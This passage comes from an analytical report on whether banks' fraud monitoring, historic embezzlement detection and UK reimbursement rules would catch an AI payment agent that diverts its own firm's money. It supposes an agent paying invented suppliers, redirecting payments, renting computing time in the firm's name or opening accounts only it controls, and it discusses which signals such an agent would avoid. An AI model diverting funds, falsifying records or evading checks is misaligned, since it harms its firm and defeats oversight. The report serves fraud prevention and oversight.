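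1 = 2 × 30/√*n*, which gives *n* = 3,600 months, or 300 years.

The bank would be more likely to notice an extra payment if it looked at each payee separately, since a fifth payment in a month to a supplier that normally gets four is a much larger change than one more payment in the firm's total. But the agent could be paying an account with no regular payment pattern.

### What the bank knows about the receiving account

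The receiving bank has information that the wholesaler normally can't see and the wholesaler's agent can't edit. This includes when the account was opened, how the bank checked the holder's identity, who else pays into the account, and where the money goes next.

Banks use this information to find mule accounts. Suppose a student's account normally receives a few hundred pounds a month. It then receives £2,300 from the wholesaler, and £2,250 leaves ten minutes later. The receiving bank has good reason to investigate, even though the wholesaler's instruction was in order.

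A false supplier's account might also look odd if the wholesaler were its only source of income. An established box maker like Bexford Boxes presumably has many customers, and its account should show payments for wages, rent and cardboard. A receiving bank could in principle check for these differences, but an honest new business with one customer would look much the same as a false supplier. Having a business account doesn't guarantee that a supplier is honest either. Banks told Open Banking (2026), the body that oversees British standards for payments started through outside apps, that business accounts on the receiving side of frauds can create new vulnerabilities.

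The paying bank doesn't automatically know all this. It can see whether its other customers have paid the account and whether they complained, but for the rest it depends on what other banks share. British banks share a lot about suspected criminals. Members of UK Finance exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, and its intelligence unit counted 12,438 disrupted money mules.

Such data helps only if the agent sends the money to an account that already has a bad record, as a mule account might. An agent diverting money has no particular need to use such an account.

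### Scoring payments across the whole network

The operator of a payment system can see patterns that no single bank can. Project Hertha, a joint experiment by the Bank of England and the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested how much this view helps identify financial crime. The BIS Innovation Hub published the results in June 2025 in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

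The team had no suitable real data with criminal accounts already marked, so it used models trained on anonymised bank records to create artificial customers. These customers had 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and made 308 million transactions over a year. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. The risk factors included new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour and rapid onward transfers.

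Each imaginary bank had full data on its own customers. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver, but for every bank. The team then flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts under each approach and compared the shares of illicit accounts found.

| Schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
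|---|---|---|---|
| Types used in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The BIS Innovation Hub reports the overall gain as 12%, or five percentage points, and the gain for new types as 26%. It calls the improvement "material, but small". Network data helped most with complicated schemes that ran through many accounts at different banks. A diversion into a single account has no such pattern unless a mule network then moves the money on.

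Hertha's data also contained no corporate accounts and no payments between businesses, so the 49% can't serve as an estimate for the wholesaler. A more directly relevant finding is that models trained on confirmed cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while models that only looked for anomalies found 6%. More than nine in ten of the anomaly models' alarms were false. Banks are unlikely to have many confirmed diversions by AI agents to train on, so they would have to hope that such diversions resemble older frauds, or rely on anomaly detection, which did badly in Hertha.

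A separate British trial used records of real payments. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, announced in *Pay.UK partners with Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace* (2023) that the three companies would receive past Faster Payments data from participating banks. According to FStech's *Pay UK Visa Fraud Detection Pilot*, the trial ran for three months and each company built its own models. Visa says the data covered more than half of Britain's annual transfers between accounts.

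*Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports that the models raised fraud detection by 40% on average, with five false alarms for every fraud found. This would detect £112 million of fraud a year. One real fraud in every six alarms is a workable rate for investigators, and far better than the one in 10,500 in the name-check example. Visa (2024) claims that its model identified 54% of the fraudulent transactions that had got past the banks' systems.

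These results from real payments are encouraging, but Visa sells the product, and all three companies worked on past payments, so nobody had to decide in seconds whether to stop a payment or call a customer. A trial like this also needs a record of which past payments were fraudulent. If a firm had never noticed a diversion, the trial would probably have counted the payment as legitimate and a model's correct flag as a false alarm.

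### What the prevention figures count

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal, according to UK Finance. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's consent, so the figure covers attempts by outsiders. Almost four-fifths of it is card fraud.

| Unauthorised fraud in 2025 | Prevented | Lost |
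|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333.3 million | £594.9 million |
| Remote banking | £240.2 million | £104.4 million |
| Cheques | £107.4 million | £4.1 million |

Remote banking fraud is the closest to the wholesaler's situation because it involves transfers out of an account online, by phone or through an app. Banks stopped 70% of it by value, up from 65% the year before. But in these cases a criminal had gained access to someone else's account, so the bank could look for an unfamiliar device or an odd session, which would not help it detect the wholesaler's agent.

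In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the genuine customer sends the payment, just as the firm's genuine agent does in a diversion. UK Finance reports that APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, but gives no industry total for the amount prevented. Visa says banks identify only 25% of APP cases, though it sells fraud detection and benefits from a low figure.

The APP figures do show that fraud by dishonest payees has become harder to stop. UK Finance separates these cases, in which the payer pays the intended person or business, from cases in which a fraudster redirects money meant for a legitimate payee. Redirection fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest payees, such as in investment and purchase scams, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance notes that CoP and warnings can help against redirection, whereas investment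 scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. The changed-account case resembles redirection and the invented-supplier case resembles payment to a dishonest payee, although nobody has deceived the agent in either case.

### Two tests of detection for paying agents

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detection on agents that buy online services. They work at Gordon AI and tested their own detectors. Using statistics from 1,068 real payments and 1,647 catalogued services, they generated artificial purchases and added 20 kinds of fraud. In six of these, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should.

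The detectors' thresholds were set using only honest purchases, with a target of flagging no more than 10% of them. In the main test, the detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, each a series of actions by one agent. The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud.

| Fraud | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Payment above the agent's limit | 90% |
| One large payment split into several small ones | 53% |
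| Payment redirected to another payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller overcharges | 3% |

An identity check can't detect the overcharging seller, because the domain, payment address and service are all genuine. A price check is also unreliable, because the dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted, but about one in seven honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quote. In the wholesaler's genuine-seller case, the agent is at fault and the seller may charge a fair price, so a price check would be even less likely to detect the problem.

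The detectors did flag every session in which a seller had deliberately caused the agent to pay twice. Each purchase carried an identifier for the agent's original intention, so the detectors could tell a second charge for the same purchase from a new purchase. A bank that receives two £2,300 transfers for boxes has no such identifier. A purchase-order number could serve the same purpose, as long as the agent can't make one up.

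With about 30 test sessions for each kind of fraud, the margin of error is 19 percentage points, so the difference between 3% and 6% could easily be chance. The payments were also tiny, with a median of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, checking a payment of that size by hand would cost 143 times its value. This isn't a problem at the wholesaler, where the average payment is £2,270. The number of payments to review is a more general problem. The detectors caught 44% of frauds with a review budget of 10% and 69% with a budget of 20%. At the wholesaler, a 20% budget would mean reviewing 176 payments a month.

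Srivastava and Paul also warn that a patient seller can shift the history a detector relies on. They recommend comparing prices with a reference outside the transaction, such as the price the seller advertises to all buyers. For the wholesaler, an equivalent would be what other firms pay for the same goods, but a bank doesn't normally receive prices.

A second test concerns agents that hold valid credentials but have come under an attacker's control. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) proposes a system that combines a fraud score with rules on what each agent may buy. Ogunsusi, a fraud risk manager at American Express, tested his own system by assigning simulated agents to about 1.3 million artificial card transactions and adding 12,317 attacks.

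Adding customers' past behaviour to the basic transaction data raised the F1 score for fraud detection from 52% to 67%. This score combines the share of frauds found with the share of alarms that are correct. Information about the agents, such as their spending limits, raised it only to 69%.

The system detected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, as expected, because it checks for this directly. Of the payments by compromised agents, it detected 72% and approved 27%. It rejected or sent for review about 1% of legitimate transactions, which would be nine payments a month at the wholesaler.

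This evidence does not justify expecting a bank to catch 72% of real diversions. The result depends on how far the simulated attacks departed from normal behaviour, and Ogunsusi says they may not capture the complexity of real ones. The amount was the model's strongest predictor, and activity at night was another. The model would have much less evidence for flagging an agent that diverts £2,300 in the middle of the morning.

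### Queries, holds and recalls

When a score crosses the threshold, the bank may contact the firm by phone, text message, app or API. Like notices about limits, the query has to reach a person rather than the agent.

The content of the query also matters, because a finance director who can check only the agent's records will probably approve the payment. If the bank tells her that the recipient's account is new or that other customers have reported it, she learns something the agent could not have written into the firm's records. Privacy rules and the risk of alerting a criminal may limit how much the bank can disclose. In Britain, the bank may also have a statutory power to delay the payment while it makes enquiries.

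Once a payment has left, the firm's bank can only ask for the money back. The firm reports the payment to its bank, which contacts the receiving bank. The receiving bank checks whether the money is still in the account and freezes it if it has grounds to. UK Finance describes a shared platform on which banks open cases in real time, because a quick warning greatly increases the chance of freezing the money. An account holder who expects the payment can send it on as soon as it arrives, and the receiving bank then has to contact a third bank.

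Diverted payments will often be reported too late to recall. If the agent diverts the payment meant for Bexford Boxes, Bexford's bookkeeper may be the first to notice, when she finds an unpaid invoice days or weeks later. She will probably email the wholesaler's accounts department, where the agent may read the message. Somebody at the firm needs to receive suppliers' complaints directly, or even a fast recall service will start late.

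A recall also works poorly when the recipient is honest. If a cloud company has delivered the computing time it sold, its bank has no obvious reason to freeze the money. The wholesaler would have to cancel the contract or negotiate a refund.

### The five cases

These results assume that the agent uses its normal connection and that the bank sends its queries to a person.

| Case | What might raise the score | Likely result |
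|---|---|---|
| Changed account | First payment to the account, and any bad record it has | Query if the account looks suspicious, otherwise release |
| Invented supplier | The same | The same |
| Genuine seller | An unusual amount or a new type of seller | Release |
| Small sums | Only the receiving account | Release unless the account looks suspicious |
| Other rail | Nothing in the wholesaler's transfers | No effect |

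In the changed-account case, monitoring can usefully supplement a name check. The two are fairly independent, since one depends on the name and the other on the account's behaviour. If the account belongs to a mule, the bank may stop the payment even if the firm has ignored the name warning.

In the invented-supplier case, monitoring can flag a suspicious account that passes name verification. However, a false supplier with an established account and no criminal links would probably pass both checks.

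Almost any fraud model would rate a payment to the cloud company's account as low risk, because the account is old, its owner is well known, and thousands of firms pay into it. The bank might notice if the wholesaler had never bought computing time before, but firms often start using cloud services.

Repeated small payments give the receiving bank more chances to notice something suspicious, and a fraud report from another victim could expose the whole series. Without such a report, each new payment makes the account more familiar to the wholesaler's bank. An account that at first scored 20 points for being new to the firm may score none after a year.

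If the agent pays by card, the card issuer and the card network still run their own fraud monitoring on the payment. But the card issuer may know nothing about the wholesaler's bank transfers.

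## What banks noticed when people with valid access diverted money

There seems to be no public case yet of a bank catching an AI agent that diverted its own firm's money. The closest cases involve people who could make payments and diverted the money, as the finance chiefs of Koss Corporation and the city of Dixon did. Bangladesh Bank is a looser comparison because it lost money to outsiders who had stolen its login.

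### Personal card bills at Koss Corporation

Sujata Sachdeva, vice president of finance at the Milwaukee headphone maker Koss, was one of three people entitled to make payments from the company's accounts at Park Bank, a local bank. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, she embezzled about $34 million over ten years, until someone noticed in December 2009. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Koss Corp. v. Park Bank* gives the period as about twelve years.

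In a plea agreement cited by the American stock market regulator, the SEC (2010), she admitted to 206 wire transfers, worth more than $16 million, from Koss's accounts to American Express, which had issued her personal credit card. She also admitted to more than 500 cashier's cheques worth about $17.5 million. A bank writes a cashier's cheque on its own funds after taking the money from the customer, so a positive pay list of Koss's own cheques would not have covered them.

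Koss required its chief executive to approve invoices of $5,000 or more, but the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 22138* (2011) alleges that Sachdeva could send large wires and order cashier's cheques outside that procedure. The senior accountant who reconciled the company's bank statements helped her by making false entries in the books and preparing at least one false bank statement, a copy of Park Bank's for July 2006 with six transactions missing. The wholesaler would be in a similar position if the agent that pays its bills also reconciled its accounts.

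Park Bank saw only pieces of this. Sachdeva's colleagues phoned in her orders for cashier's cheques and collected the cheques. Nobody at the bank called her to check, though she would have confirmed the orders anyway. Some payees appeared only as initials, such as "S.F.A. Inc." for the department store Saks Fifth Avenue. Park Bank also sent seven wires, totalling $2 million, to Koss's own accounts at banks in Chicago, which looked to Park Bank like a company moving its own money. Sachdeva paid American Express from those accounts.

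American Express could see that a company was paying a private person's card bill. It had a unit that analysed wire transfers used to pay card accounts, and Koss later sued over how long this unit took to act. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Koss Corp. v. American Express Co* (2013) sets out Koss's allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage:

- In October 2008, American Express knew that Sachdeva had paid $120,000 of card bills from Koss's accounts. It learned that she worked there and earned about $200,000 a year.
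- In August 2009, an analyst found that she had bought about $3.5 million of luxury goods since then and paid with Koss's money. A colleague recognised a "clear case of embezzlement" and recommended contacting Koss.
- On 18 December 2009, American Express contacted Koss.

Koss reported losing $10.3 million between 1 July 2009 and the discovery of the theft in December, or about $1.8 million a month. At that rate, the delay from early August until the discovery cost it roughly $8 million.

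The alarm therefore came from a designed control, but that control belonged to the company that received the money. If Koss's allegations are right, it detected the theft quite well but failed because nobody acted on it for four months. None of Koss's banks appears to have warned Koss, although Sachdeva took about $8.5 million in the financial year to June 2009, a fifth of Koss's reported sales.

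Of the five diversions, this is closest to the genuine-seller case, because the shops and the card company were real and delivered what she paid for. For Park Bank, the money that went through Chicago also resembles the other-rail case. An agent's case would differ from Sachdeva's if the agent rented computing time in the wholesaler's name, because the customer and the payer would be the same company and the cloud company would have no mismatch to notice.

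### The ruling in Koss v. Park Bank

Koss also sued Park Bank, but dropped its negligence claim in 2013 and argued instead that the bank had acted in bad faith under a Wisconsin statute about people who handle money for others. In 2019, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the bad-faith claim.

According to the lead opinion, bad faith requires dishonesty. A bank employee acts in bad faith, for example, if she knows compelling and obvious facts that suggest embezzlement and deliberately looks no further for fear of what she might find. The opinion concedes that much in the case would support a negligence claim, but carelessness does not amount to bad faith under this statute.

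The opinion also helps explain why nobody at the bank noticed. Over ten years, 49 employees issued 359 cashier's cheques for Sachdeva, about seven each. One employee testified years later that the number of orders was "strange". Under the lead opinion, each transaction is judged separately, and the statute did not oblige the bank to combine what different employees knew.

Present-day monitoring software would have all 359 cheques in one place and could easily combine them, so Park Bank's record is weak evidence of what a bank would miss in 2026. It is better evidence that a bank acting honestly can process a very large diversion when it arrives as a series of ordinary requests.

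Hamilton Consulting notes that only two of the seven justices wrote the lead opinion. Three others agreed with the result in a separate opinion, and two dissented. The lead opinion's definition of bad faith therefore carries less weight than a majority's would.

### An account in the city of Dixon's name

Rita Crundwell handled all the finances of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*. On 18 December 1990, she opened a bank account in the city's name, called "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", the department said when a court sentenced her. The initials stood for a sewer development reserve, and she alone controlled the account.

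According to an affidavit summarised in Shaw Local's *Crundwell pleads guilty to wire fraud charge* (2012), Crundwell took more than $53 million over 22 years, or about $3,400 for every resident. The thefts ended when she was arrested on 17 April 2012.

The U.S. Department of Justice gives one day's work, 8 September 2009, as an example:

1. Crundwell wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 from two of the city's accounts and paid both into its Capital Development Fund account.
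2. Later that day she wrote a cheque for $350,000 to "Treasurer" and paid it into the secret account.
3. To explain the $350,000 to the city's auditors, she made a false invoice from the State of Illinois.

Until the money reached the secret account, the banks could see only a city paying itself. A name check would probably have returned a match, because the account was in the city's name. Fifth Third, which held the account, could see much more, including payments from a sewer reserve for horses and personal credit cards. The U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement records one transfer of $225,000 from the secret account to an account of Crundwell's horse business at another bank. Fifth Third does not seem to have alerted anyone else at the city.

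According to widely published accounts, a colleague discovered the scheme in 2011 while filling in for Crundwell during a long absence. The colleague asked for all of the city's bank statements and found an account she did not recognise. The discovery was mostly chance, since nobody had sent Crundwell away to test her books. Some firms create this kind of check deliberately by making finance staff take holidays while somebody else does their work.

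Fifth Third helped by keeping an account record that Crundwell could not alter, but the record became useful only after more than 20 years, when a second person looked at it.

The Dixon case most resembles the invented-supplier case. It is harder to catch in one respect, because a transfer between a customer's own accounts looks safer than a payment to a new supplier. But it may also be harder for an agent to copy. A bank normally asks who is opening an account for a business and on whose authority. The city's treasurer could answer that easily, but an agent could do so only if the firm had already given it the power to open accounts.

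### The orders sent in Bangladesh Bank's name

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 4 February 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to send orders for payments from that account through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. The New York Fed later said that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders (Fortune, 2016).

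Hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank, according to a complaint the bank filed in a New York court (Bangladesh Bank, 2019). About $101 million left the account, and a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million of it because of irregularities. The remaining $81,001,662.12 reached accounts in false names at RCBC, a bank in the Philippines, and then disappeared into casinos. Banks therefore stopped or returned more than nine-tenths of what the hackers tried to take.

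According to the complaint, RCBC had opened the accounts nearly a year earlier, and the hackers sent their orders after working hours at the start of the weekend in Bangladesh, to get the money out before either bank noticed. Nobody would have been in the office to answer a query from New York. A firm whose AI agent makes payments has the opposite problem, because the agent is always available to answer the bank's query but may be the one that sent the order.

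It is hard to tell whether designed controls saved the rest of the money. Fortune reported that banks blocked or reversed many of the orders, but also that the $81 million got through after a series of oversights and miscommunications. Press accounts attribute part of the success to coincidence. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list, so the orders went to people for review. Sanctions screening is a designed control, but not one meant to detect theft. The Sri Lankan bank's decision is better evidence that a receiving bank can stop a payment that the sender's bank has released.

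Speed mattered more in the Bangladesh Bank theft than at Koss or Dixon. The theft took days at most, and the bank had recovered only about $15 million by the end of 2016. It filed a further case in New York in 2020, and InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied* reports that the case is continuing. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC (*Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC*, 2025).

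The theft resembles the invented-supplier case only in that the false names matched the receiving accounts. The hackers had to take as much as they could before Monday, and they tried to take about two-thirds of the reserves Bangladesh Bank usually held in the account. An agent that expects to be paying the bills next year doesn't need to take the money so quickly.

### How employers discover fraud by their own staff

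Famous cases are unusual, so a broader source is more useful for showing how such thefts come to light. The best is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The median duration was 12 months and the median loss was $104,000. For billing schemes, which include payments to false suppliers, the medians were 14 months and $90,000.

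| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

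Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11%, and banks and other financial institutions 3%. Tips started 43% of the cases, so tips from banks and other financial institutions started about 1.3% of them. Banks may have started a few more, because some law enforcement notifications could have begun with a bank's report to the authorities.

The 1.3% comes from a selected set of cases, so it does not measure how many diversions banks catch. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case he or she had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. This leaves out the many frauds that nobody has discovered, which would lower the banks' share if we could count them. It also leaves out the many payments that banks refused on the spot, which would raise it. Those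 payments cost the employer nothing and might never reach a fraud investigator.

The same problem affects the figures on how long frauds lasted. Frauds found by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those found through tips. Monitoring may well be faster, but it may also find mainly the frauds that leave an obvious pattern in the data, while the others continue until a colleague reports them.

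Slow diversions are probably underrepresented too. ACFE calculates that the typical fraud costs its victim $9,400 a month, while the wholesaler in the small-sums case loses £2,270, well under half as much. An investigator choosing the largest case of the past two years would be unlikely to choose that one.

### Signals that would remain if an agent were paying

These cases show which facts led to people being caught, and we can ask whether the same facts would exist if the wholesaler's agent were sending the money. We can't use the cases to estimate what share of diversions a bank would catch.

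| What gave people away | Who could see it | If an agent were paying |
|---|---|---|
| Company money paid a private person's bill | The card company | Absent if the agent buys in the firm's name |
| Purchases far exceeded the buyer's salary | The card company | Absent, because an agent has no salary |
| A payment had irregularities | The receiving bank | Possible, but less likely from an agent that sends routine payments every day |
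| The firm's statements included an unknown account | Anyone who got them from the bank | Present, if a person gets them directly |
| A supplier or customer complained | The firm's staff | Present in the changed-account case, if the complaint reaches a person |
| A colleague became suspicious | The firm's staff | Mostly absent |

The last row matters most for the firm. In ACFE's data, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. Crundwell, for example, owned 400 horses when she was caught, according to the University of New Mexico's *Dixon Fraud*. An AI agent has no personal spending for colleagues to notice. It also doesn't need human accomplices, whereas about half of ACFE's cases involved two or more people, any of whom could have talked. A firm that replaces its accounts staff with an agent loses many of the people who might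 have given a tip, and the bank would have to notice much more than it does now to make up for them.

The signal American Express had, a company paying for somebody's furs, has only a weak equivalent when an AI agent diverts the money. A wholesaler paying its own bill for computing time might look slightly odd, but much less so.

The signal from Dixon carries over best to an AI agent, since the agent can't rewrite the bank's records. The finance director could have the bank send statements straight to her and ask it every quarter for a list of all accounts in the firm's name. She could also suspend the agent for a week, as firms do with compulsory holidays for staff, and have her staff pay the bills from the original orders and answer the suppliers' emails.

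An account like Crundwell's would appear on the first list from the bank. The rented computing time would be harder to find, because it would look like an ordinary charge from a well-known company on the statement until someone asked who had ordered it.

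## Authorised push payment fraud rules and whom they protect

A firm that notices a diversion too late to stop it will want its money back. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. APP fraud resembles diversion because in both, the payment comes from the genuine customer.

The wholesaler is almost certainly too large to claim a refund under these rules, though, and a smaller firm would have trouble showing that its agent's diversion of money was fraud. Both may still benefit a little, because the rules give banks a financial reason to check who receives a payment.

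### What a British bank must refund

The rules cover transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments and CHAPS, a same-day system used mainly for large payments. They apply to most banks and payment companies on those two rails. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) describes a claim that runs roughly like this:

1. The customer reports the scam to her bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours.
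2. Her bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days but can pause the clock while it waits for information, up to a limit of 35 business days.
3. If the claim qualifies, her bank refunds the loss up to £85,000. It may deduct an excess of up to £100.
4. The receiving bank pays her bank half of the refund.

On a loss of £2,300, the customer would get back £2,200 after the full £100 excess, and each bank would pay £1,100. If her bank waived the excess, it would pay the extra £100 itself.

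A bank can refuse a claim if the last payment in it was made more than 13 months earlier. A victim can therefore claim for a long series of payments at once, as long as they belong to the same scam and none was made before October 2024. At £2,270 a month, the losses would take just over three years to reach the £85,000 cap.

The bank can also refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, which the regulator interprets as a significant degree of carelessness. Customers have to pay attention to specific warnings, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank has to prove gross negligence. If its warning reached only the firm's AI agent, the bank might argue that the firm ignored the warning, and the firm might reply that no person saw it.

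The rules do not cover card payments, international transfers or payments made through other payment systems. They also exclude civil disputes, in which a customer paid a legitimate supplier and is unhappy with what it delivered.

Pay.UK keeps the detailed Faster Payments rules in *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2026), whose version 4.0 dates from 1 May 2026.

### Who counts as a consumer

Only "consumers" can claim. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)* (2024), which legally binds the banks, these include charities with an annual income below £1 million and microenterprises, as well as individuals. A microenterprise employs fewer than ten people and has an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €2 million.

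The wholesaler pays its suppliers £24 million a year, so its turnover is far too high to qualify. It could in theory qualify on its balance sheet, but one month's stock would cost about £2 million, which is already over the €2 million limit. It would have to hold much less than a month's stock and run the business with nine people.

An AI agent presumably doesn't count as an employee. A small firm that replaces staff with agents could therefore drop below ten employees and gain protection, provided it also meets one of the financial limits.

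### Three claims put to the definition

A hypothetical print shop has four employees and a turnover of €600,000, so it easily qualifies as a microenterprise, and it lets an AI agent pay its bills. The table shows how the regulator's definition applies to three Faster Payments between UK accounts: one diverted by the wholesaler's agent, one diverted by the print shop's agent, and one that an outsider tricked the print shop's agent into making.

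| What the definition requires | Wholesaler, agent diverts | Print shop, agent diverts | Print shop, outsider deceives agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer is a consumer | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person acts fraudulently or dishonestly | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| This manipulates, deceives or persuades the consumer into paying | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable |
| The consumer authorises the payment | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
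| The consumer does not control the receiving account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The recipient or the purpose is not what the consumer intended | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |

The wholesaler's claim fails on the first line, so its bank need not consider the rest. Any right to a refund would have to come from general law or the wholesaler's contract with the bank.

The print shop's claim satisfies the first line, but it probably fails on the second if the shop's agent diverted the money without any outsider's involvement. English law treats human beings and companies as persons, but not software. The agent may have deceived the owner, in the ordinary sense of the word, by recording the payment as a bill for paper, but that may not help her because the definition requires a person's dishonesty.

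Her best hope would be to find a dishonest recipient, such as an account holder who had sent the agent a false invoice. If the agent had rented computing time from an honest cloud company, there would be no such recipient.

The claim is much stronger when an outsider deceived the agent. Suppose a fraudster sends a forged letter saying that the shop's paper supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the supplier record and pays. A person has acted dishonestly, and the money has gone to someone the shop did not mean to pay.

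The bank could still object that the fraudster deceived only software, and that nobody at the shop believed anything false. The shop could reply that a firm has no mind, so a fraudster can deceive it only through whoever or whatever acts for it. If the fraudster had deceived a human bookkeeper, the bank would hardly argue that the shop had not been deceived. The reply is reasonable, but the regulator's definition does not mention AI agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons predicts in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* that regulators will probably need to extend the rules to agents manipulated through, for example, hidden instructions or deceptive product listings.

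A receiving account in the consumer's name counts as the consumer's only if the consumer can also access it and pay from it. If the agent had opened an account in the print shop's name and kept the only log-in, as Crundwell did in Dixon, the shop could argue that it did not control the account.

### Did the firm consent?

Authorisation is arguable in all three claims because the definition requires explicit consent to the payment or to a series of payments that includes it. If the print shop's owner looked at the payment and approved it, she clearly consented, even if the agent or a fraudster misled her. If she only told the agent to pay the bills each month, she would have to argue that this was explicit consent to a series.

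Banks can't skip the question. Slides from the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 7* (2024) list the questions a bank should ask about each payment in a claim, and one is whether the victim authorised it. The Payment Systems Regulator's later guidance has three answers that bear on agents, none of them written with AI in mind:

- In explaining which accounts the rules cover, it accepts that a customer may authorise payments "indirectly through an agent".
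- A payment made by a customer's accountant or lawyer may qualify if the customer personally authorised it.
- If a customer hands control of her account to a fraudster, the fraudster's payments do not qualify, although they may count as unauthorised payments under other rules.

The first answer helps the print shop. The answer about accountants probably hurts it, because the owner did not personally authorise the payments the agent made by itself. The comparison with a fraudster is less close, since she gave the agent control for a legitimate reason.

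Pinsent Masons gives the example of a consumer who grants an agent a budget of £100 a month. She has not authorised any specific purchase, so it is hard to tell which purchases are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators may ask separately whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits and whether each payment stayed within them. A diverted payment could pass both tests if the limits covered only amounts.

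If the print shop argues that the agent's consent counts as the shop's, the bank can answer that the agent's intention does too, so the diverted money went where the shop intended. To win, the shop has to persuade the bank that the agent could consent, but not form intentions, on the shop's behalf. This problem mostly disappears when an outsider deceived the agent, because the agent also meant to pay the real supplier.

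If the bank rejects the claim, the owner can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which considers what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026. The consultation's stated aim is to make banks apply the rules more consistently, though its scope may change.

### Did the rules reduce fraud?

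The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The resulting *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) draws on data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It estimates that the value of APP scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. This estimate uses data from 19 of the firms and adjusts for the peak in losses every summer.

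| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of APP losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Share of reimbursable losses that sending banks recovered | No data | 16% |

The 65% covers all confirmed APP losses in the data, including many that the rules don't cover. For reimbursable scams alone, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share of money returned to victims at 89% in the first quarter of 2026.

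Getting a refund is much easier than recovering the stolen money. Sending banks recovered some of the stolen money in only 28% of claims, and Frontier Economics can't tell whether this was an improvement because nobody collected comparable data before the rules. A firm with no right to a refund, such as the wholesaler, depends entirely on recovery.

The evaluation can't isolate the effect of the rules because they applied to every bank at once, which left no comparable group without them. In the same years, some banks began preparing before the start date, and more banks adopted Confirmation of Payee. Fraudsters also had better AI tools, so fraud might have risen without the rules. If so, a comparison with 2023 understates the rules' effect.

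Frontier Economics relies instead on how the fall differed between firms. The five firms where scam money had made up the largest share of incoming payments cut that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the smallest shares cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut theirs at all. Firms with the most to lose under the new rules therefore improved the most, as one would expect if the rules worked.

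But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next, and some of the worst had weak controls that they might have strengthened even without the rules. Falls this large are hard to explain entirely in these ways, so the rules probably contributed, though how much is unknown.

The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million fall to the refund rules, while Frontier Economics concludes only that the rules were at least partly responsible. In *PSR's evaluation of APP fraud reimbursement* (2026), Pay.UK's David Crawford credits efforts across the payments industry, including the refund rules.

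Some fraud also seems to have moved to international payments, which the rules don't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, it would offset more than half of the £73 million.

### Why UK Finance reports an increase

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. The two differ mainly because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid.

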